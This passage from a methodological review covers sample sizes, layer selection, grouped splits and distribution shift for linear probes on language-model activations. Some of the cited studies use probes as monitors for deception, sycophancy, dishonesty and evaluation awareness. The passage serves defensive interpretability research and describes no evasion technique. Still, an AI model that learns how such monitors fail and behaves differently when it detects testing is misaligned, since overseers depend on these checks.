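Each shuffle has to assign the same labels at every layer. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) explains why for a test that looks for the layer where a property first appears in a protein model. The test requires five consecutive layers to score above a threshold. If every layer had its own shuffle, the scores of neighbouring layers would no longer rise and fall together. Chance runs of five would then seem rarer than they are, and the test would give too many false alarms. A test based on the maximum would instead miss more real signals, because separate shuffles make the layers independent, which raises the maximum that chance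 can produce.

With 32 layers and five-fold cross-validation, 200 shuffles take 32,000 fits. *Excess Separability* (2026) avoids most of this work by using ridge regression, which fits the labels by penalised least squares. The held-out predictions are then a matrix multiplied by the list of labels. The matrix depends only on the activations, so it can be reused for every shuffle. The paper estimates that 1,000 shuffles across 24 layers would take seconds on a laptop. Its final test uses a single comparison fixed in advance, which needs no correction for the number of layers.

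A small p-value shows that at least one layer carries information about the labels, but it doesn't measure how inflated the best score is. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* describes the scores on shuffled labels as measuring exactly how much selection adds, which is true only when no layer has any signal. If one layer is far better than the others, the best score on shuffled labels may be well above chance even though the best score on the real labels is barely inflated.

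### Using a fixed layer or several layers

An experimenter can avoid selection optimism by choosing the layer before seeing any scores. Lee and colleagues compared this with other ways of using the layers, and the table gives the average AUROC for each over their nine model-dataset pairs.

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Layer a quarter of the way up | 0.910 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Layer three quarters of the way up | 0.934 |
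| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Best single layer, chosen after the fact | 0.952 |
| Average of the probes at all layers | 0.944 |
| Average of five probes chosen by cross-validation | 0.954 |
| Three layers joined into one vector | 0.870 |
| Attention across layers (CLAP) | 0.928 |

Always using the middle layer scores 0.011 lower than using the best layer. With 100 validation examples, an AUROC of 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.025. Comparing layers on the same examples cancels some of this noise, but choosing a layer with so few examples could easily give one worse than the middle layer. A fixed middle layer is therefore a reasonable choice when labels are very scarce. It also protects against odd validation results, such as those in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), where validation gave layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two probes. The probes at those layers were weak or near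 chance on most of the evaluations, and the paper's main results use layers 22 and 36 instead.

The middle layer isn't best for every property. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* selected layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations. Kale and Vishwanath's rule of taking the most central of the near-best layers is a compromise.

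Averaging over all 32 layers also involves no selection. Each layer has its own probe, and the final score is the mean of the probes' probabilities. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, this was slightly better than the middle layer overall but worse on TruthfulQA (0.916 against 0.924), probably because the weaker layers made the average worse. Their method, LayerMix, averages only the five layers with the best cross-validated scores on the training data, which were usually next to one another.

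Averaging helps because some of the noise in the separate probes cancels out. If the noise in each of K probes has variance v and any two have correlation r, the noise in their average has variance

v·(r + (1 − r)/K)

If five probes have a correlation of 0.8 and each has variance v, their average has variance 0.84v, so averaging probes from neighbouring layers can bring only a small improvement. LayerMix beat the best single layer by between 0.0004 and 0.0086 in the nine combinations. Averaging three, seven or ten layers scored 0.952 or 0.953, so the number of layers hardly mattered.

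LayerMix is useful mainly because it doesn't require knowing the best layer. Lee and colleagues picked their best single layer, which they call the oracle layer, using the same scores they report, so its score of 0.952 may be slightly inflated. LayerMix selected its layers within the training folds and still did at least as well. Lee and colleagues estimate that it gives 15% to 20% fewer false alarms than the middle layer when the probe catches 90% of hallucinations.

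There are 201,376 ways to choose five layers from 32, compared with 32 ways to choose one. Using the same validation set to rank the layers and to certify the averaged probe's error to within 2.5 points therefore takes about 14,000 examples under the union bound, instead of the 7,010 needed when choosing one layer. With a fresh test set, certifying the averaged probe's error takes no more examples than certifying a single-layer probe's.

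Joining the layers into one long vector can greatly increase the number of training labels needed. In the running case, the vector has L × d = 131,072 coordinates, and a single fit must estimate a weight for each. In the worst case for a separable property, the number of examples needed for an average error of 5% rises from 82,000 to 2.6 million. For two round clusters with s = 4, the mass-mean probe would need about 68,500 examples instead of 2,100 if the other layers add noise but no separation. When the experimenter averages separate probes instead, each fit still estimates only 4,097 numbers, and all the fits can use the same labels.

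Real layers overlap, so the increase is usually smaller than 32-fold. If all the layers were exact copies of one another, joining them would add no new directions and require no extra labels. Even so, Lee and colleagues found that joining just three layers lowered the AUROC to 0.870, below that of any of the three alone. They used the same penalty strength as for a single layer, so a penalty chosen for the longer vector might recover part of the loss.

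More elaborate combinations let the weight of each layer depend on the input. In 2025, Suresh and colleagues proposed one called cross-layer attention probing (CLAP), which passes the vectors from all layers through a small transformer. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, CLAP scored below the middle layer alone. CLAP was at some disadvantage, because it trained on two thirds of the examples while the other probes trained on four fifths. Lee and colleagues also used prepared answers, whereas CLAP was designed for text that the model generates itself.

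## Examples that are dependent, rare or from another source

The sample sizes given so far are for independent examples from the same source as the text on which the probe will be used. Real datasets often differ. Ten thousand labelled tokens may come from only a hundred texts, in which case labelling more tokens in those texts adds little. An experimenter may have only five examples of the behaviour that matters. The probe may also run on text quite unlike its training data, and labelling more examples from the training source may then add nothing.

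### Counting texts instead of tokens

Suppose a test set has m tokens from each of G texts, and the probe's mistakes on any two tokens of the same text have correlation r. By the formula for averaging correlated probes in the previous section, the observed error is as noisy as an average over

G·m/(1 + (m − 1)·r)

independent tokens. With 100 texts of 100 tokens each and r = 0.2, the 10,000 labelled tokens are worth about 480. However long the texts are, each counts for at most 1/r tokens, which is five in this example.

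An experimenter rarely knows r in advance. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to the share of mistakes within each text, because that share always lies between 0 and 1. In the running case, 1,060 independent texts of equal length are therefore enough to measure a finished probe's error rate to within 0.05, whatever r is. The 7,010 validation examples for choosing among 32 layers also have to be independent texts, people or templates for the full guarantee to hold.

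Repeating an analysis on the same data doesn't create independent evidence. Hai and Li ran their whole detection procedure on pure noise, averaging five rounds of cross-validation with different random splits. When they treated the five rounds as independent, they detected a signal in 22% to 37% of cases instead of the intended 5%.

Sentences made from a template also vary less than natural ones. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase their template sentences, the measured separation s fell by about half, and for gender in Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 8.3 to 2.8. In the earlier calculation for two round clusters, halving s from 6 to 3 raised the number of examples needed to get within five points of the best probe from 190 to 3,100.

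### Grouped splits

Dependent examples do more harm when they are split between the training and test sets. If a random split puts one version of a sentence in the training set and another in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the sentence. A grouped split prevents this by keeping everything from one text, person or template in the same set. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, gives the typical warning sign as a much higher score under a random split than under a grouped one.

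*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control experiment with two models fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe should have found nothing, but its AUROC was close to 1 because the dataset contained identical activation vectors, and ordinary cross-validation had put copies of the same vector in both the training and test folds. Keeping all copies of a vector in the same fold removed the leak.

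*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* reports a milder case. It rewrote each of 500 medical facts in four styles and trained probes on the textbook-style versions of 400 facts. The probes' AUROC on the other three styles was 0.042 higher on average when the test included the training facts than when every test fact was new.

Grouping doesn't always change the result much. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes separated corrupted from clean traces of the same problems almost perfectly, and keeping all variants of a problem in one fold changed AUROC by at most 0.003 across five models. Hai and Li found that random folds inflated AUROC by at most 0.011. They attribute this to pairing every demographic word with the same set of contexts, so that recognising a context did little to help predict the label. They still recommend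 grouped folds, since most datasets aren't designed this way. Testing with both random and grouped folds takes no extra labels, and the difference in AUROC shows how much leakage inflates the random-fold score.

### Test accuracy below chance

A random split can also make a probe look worse than guessing. Suppose a dataset of true and false statements contains ten about France, five of them true, and the split puts two of the ten in the test set. If both are true, the training set has three true and five false statements about France. A probe that has learned only to detect whether a statement is about France will then wrongly label both test statements false. If one is true and the other false, the training set has four of each, and the probe does no better than guessing.

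Both test statements have the same label with probability 4/9, so the average accuracy is (5/9) × 50%, or about 28%. This happens because the dataset is exactly balanced, so a test set with more true statements than false ones leaves more false statements than true ones for training, and vice versa. If the statements were drawn independently from a large source, the test labels would be unrelated to the training labels, and the average would be 50%. The effect is smaller in larger groups. With 1,000 statements about France and 200 of them in the test set, the same probe would average about 47.5%.

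Pairs with opposite labels are the worst case, because moving one member to the test set leaves only the opposite label in training. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on 852 activations from NQ-Swap, a dataset in which each question comes with two passages, one that agrees with the known answer and one with a different name or date swapped in. The two activation vectors are nearly the same but have opposite labels. The probe at layer 8 was right on 24.4% of held-out examples with a random split, and on 56% when both versions of a question were kept on the same side of the split.

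An accuracy far below 50% on a small balanced dataset is therefore more likely to come from the split than from the network. Yen concludes that held-out accuracy under such a split should not be used to choose a layer. In this case, the random split happened to select layer 20, which was also about the best under the grouped split, at 88% accuracy.

### When positives are scarce

The running case has two equally common classes, but perhaps only one in a thousand prompts checked by a deception monitor would be positive. An error tolerance of 0.05 is useless there, because a probe that labels every prompt negative has an error rate of only 0.001. The experimenter needs to measure recall (the share of positives that the probe catches) and the false-positive rate (the share of negatives that it flags) separately.

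Measuring recall to within 0.05 with 99% probability requires 1,060 positive examples. If one prompt in a thousand is positive and the experimenter labels prompts at random, finding that many requires labelling about a million prompts.

A common target is recall at a 1% false-positive rate, which also requires many negatives because they determine the threshold. With 100 negatives, the threshold depends on a single example. With 1,000, the observed false-positive rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so a threshold with an observed rate of 1% could easily have a true rate of 0.5% or 1.5%. With 10,000, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 points. Negatives are usually plentiful, so they are easier to collect than positives.

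Extra negatives also help with training, but only up to a point. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the noise in each coordinate of the mass-mean probe's direction has variance

1/n₊ + 1/n₋

Ten positives and ten negatives give 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2. Adding only negatives cannot bring this below 0.1, the value for 20 of each, so it helps at most as much as doubling both classes.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on two tasks. For spam, they probed layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B on emails, with 1,750 negatives. For honesty, they probed layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B on a benchmark that pressures the model to contradict what it knows, with 340 negatives. They compared these training sets with balanced ones that had the same number of positives, and gave the scarce class more weight when fitting the linear probes. The table shows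 the average effect of using all the negatives instead of a balanced set, for the five kinds of probe with the highest AUROC.

| Task | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | 1 to 10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty | 50 to 150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

The two-cluster model predicts the same pattern in AUROC. In the running case with s = 6, increasing the negatives from a balanced set to 1,750 raises the mass-mean probe's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.89 with 10 positives, but only from 0.990 to 0.998 with 100. But the gain in recall on the honesty task did not shrink with more positives, so extra negatives may still be worth using when false alarms are a serious problem.

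Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write more spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 on average, roughly as much as doubling the real ones. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse on average, apparently because they learned the style of the generated emails.

The main results come from probes trained without a validation set, since someone with only a handful of positive examples needs them all for training. The probes' settings were fixed in advance, and each model was probed at one preset layer. For the spam task, this was the layer that Kantamneni and colleagues had found best for ordinary probes.

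With so few positives, it is hard to improve on a layer chosen in advance. Suppose an experimenter compares layers using five held-out positives and any number of negatives. By the variance formula in the previous section, the AUROC of a useless probe then has a standard deviation of about 0.13. The best of 32 independent useless probes would score about 0.77 on average, so a layer with no signal could easily beat one with a real signal.

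### When few texts carry the signal

Labels can be plentiful and balanced while most of the texts contain nothing for the probe to find. Hai and Li study this case by varying α, the fraction of sentences that contain a demographic word. The others are neutral, with random labels, and Hai and Li assume that their activations form a cluster halfway between the two classes. The highest possible AUROC is then

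α²·Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)·Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Each term covers one kind of comparison between a random positive and a random negative. With probability α², both carry the signal, and the probe ranks them as well as it would without dilution. With probability 2α(1 − α), only one does, and the distance between them is half as large as when both do. Otherwise, neither does, and the probe ranks them at chance.

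Hai and Li measured s once for each of 24 combinations of model and attribute, using only sentences with a demographic word, and then predicted AUROC for nine values of α. The typical prediction error was 0.015. At α = 0.3 the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.755, but their probes, trained and tested on 300 sentences, reached 0.67 to 0.73. Part of this shortfall comes from learning the direction from few examples.

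A low score may therefore mean that the network doesn't represent the property, or that the audit was too small to detect it. To tell these apart, the expected AUROC has to exceed 0.5 by enough to stand out from the noise. With two equally common classes, this takes

n = (z₁ + z₂)²/(3·(AUROC − 0.5)²)

held-out examples. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, z₁ is 1.645, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real signal, z₂ is 0.842. Hai and Li also give a shorter formula that needs no AUROC:

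n ≈ (2.05·(z₁ + z₂)/(s·α))²

The table compares the two at α = 0.05.

| s | Exact condition | Short formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,900 | 10,400 |
| 3 | 1,680 | 1,150 |
| 8 | 875 | 160 |

The short formula holds only when s is small, because it assumes that AUROC rises in proportion to s. At s = 8 it predicts an AUROC 0.113 above chance, but when 95% of the texts are neutral, even perfectly separated classes can't score more than 0.049 above chance. An audit therefore needs at least about 870 examples, whatever the value of s. With 160 examples, it would have a 28% chance of detecting the signal instead of 80%.

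The difference matters because all the separations that Hai and Li measured on template sentences were above 8. Their abstract gives the short formula, but their advice to practitioners uses the exact condition. They also advise nearly doubling the number, to about 1,700 here, if the score comes from cross-validation, because such scores are noisier than those from one held-out set. None of these numbers includes the training examples. In their simulations, trained probes needed α to be 2 to 2.5 times as high as the theory requires for the best possible probe.

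When the signal is diluted, the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/α². Halving α from 0.05 to 0.025 raises it from 875 to about 3,400, and raises the number of texts that carry the signal from about 44 to 85. Choosing texts that are likely to contain the signal can therefore reduce the number of labels needed more than improving the probe does.

In real data, though, neutral texts may still help predict the label. Hai and Li applied their gender probes to sentences that mention a profession but no gender. The probes' AUROC for predicting whether men or women dominate the profession was 0.69 to 0.87. If the labels in a real dataset follow such stereotypes, AUROC will be higher than the formula allows, and it won't fall to 0.5 as α shrinks.

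### When the probe moves to another source

Lee and colleagues fitted their hallucination probes to prepared answers. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 817 examples from TruthfulQA, they tested whether the signal carries over to answers the model writes itself. On prepared answers, the best layer's probe had an AUROC of 0.943. The mean-difference direction from the prepared answers scored 0.477 on the model's own answers, which is within sampling error of chance. The direction between factual and hallucinated answers in the model's own writing was almost at right angles to the direction from prepared answers, with a cosine of −0.095.

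The two scores come from different probes, so their difference exaggerates the loss. In the main experiments on TruthfulQA, the mean-difference direction alone scored about 0.82 on prepared answers. Even so, the direction lost almost all of its ability to separate the classes.

More labelled prepared answers would not have fixed this. They bring the fitted probe closer to the best linear probe for prepared answers, which points in the wrong direction for generated ones. In the two-cluster model, if a probe's direction has a cosine of c with the best direction for the new source, its AUROC on that source is Φ(c·s/√2). With s = 4 and c = 0.1, the AUROC is 0.61, even with unlimited labels from the old source.

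Validation data from the old source can't reveal the problem either. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the error on 7,010 prepared answers is close to the true error on prepared answers, but it doesn't bound the error on generated answers. A larger validation set from the old source would only make the estimate for prepared answers more precise.

The three datasets in the main experiments also had different directions. The mean differences from two different datasets had an average cosine of 0.12, compared with 0.85 for two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories. Lee and colleagues then adapted probes for Mistral-7B to a new dataset using 500 examples from it. The adapted probes had an average AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on the dataset itself, although Lee and colleagues describe the result as rapid recovery.

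A change of source can do less damage than this. In the medical experiments, AUROC fell by 0.03 on new specialties, 0.10 in new writing styles, 0.12 on one new set of exam questions and 0.21 on another. Rewriting 100 questions from the hardest set in the format of the training questions didn't help, so the format probably didn't cause the drop. Kramár and colleagues note that activation probes also perform poorly on long inputs and conversations with many turns.

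### Whether the best layer changes with the source

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, 2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answers are correct. They kept the number of training examples constant while making the training data less and less like the test data. The table gives results for small neural network probes on short answers from Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 1 means an ideal ranking of the answers by correctness, and 0 means a random one.

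| Training data | Middle layer | Top layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Mix of other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other dataset with the same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several datasets with a different task | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One dataset with a different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The middle layer was better throughout, by 0.09 on the training dataset and by up to 0.49 on others. Comparing layers only on the training source would therefore greatly understate how much the choice of layer matters. The probability that the model gave to its answer, which needs no labels, scored 0.57 and beat both probes in every row except the first. Linear probes still worked well when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on each source separately, so the information was still in the activations, but its relation to correctness changed from one source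 to another.

In other experiments, the best layer changed with the images. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) probed an image network trained on ImageNet. The last layers were best for images like those in the network's training data, and became worse the more the images differed from that data. The probes were trained on the new images, so the choice of layer can matter even when a probe's labels come from the right source.

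Yen's probes were trained on NQ-Swap and then tested on a related task, detecting whether a model had replaced an altered year with the correct one while splitting a biography into separate claims. The layer 20 probe was more accurate than the layer 28 probe on held-out NQ-Swap examples (88% against 82%), but on the new task its AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.98 for layer 28. The test had only 170 claims, and random directions at layer 28 scored from 0.09 to 0.91. Layer 28 was the only layer where the probe clearly beat random directions, and even that result disappeared under one way of drawing them. This is good evidence that accuracy on NQ-Swap was a poor guide to performance on the new task, but it only weakly supports choosing layer 28.

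The medical experiments isolate the effect of the validation data. When the researchers chose each model's layer using only textbook-style questions, AUROC was 0.160 lower on the other styles. When they chose the layer with the best average over all four styles, the gap was 0.080. They chose and scored the layers on the same 100 facts, so 0.080 is probably somewhat too low.

An experimenter should therefore choose the layer using labelled examples from the source where the probe will be used, even if the training labels come from elsewhere. The union bound still applies, so 7,010 examples from the new source are enough in the running example. But if all 32 probes point in the wrong direction, even the best will perform poorly, and the new labels are more useful for training than for choosing a layer.

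When the final source isn't available, a different dataset is a partial substitute. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes to detect whether a model is being tested, one for each combination of 80 layers and six datasets, and chose the layer for each training dataset by AUROC on a separate dataset. Varying the training data can also help. In the medical experiments, spreading the same 400 training facts over all four writing styles raised AUROC on the three new styles by 0.061 on average and lowered it on textbook questions by at most 0.03.
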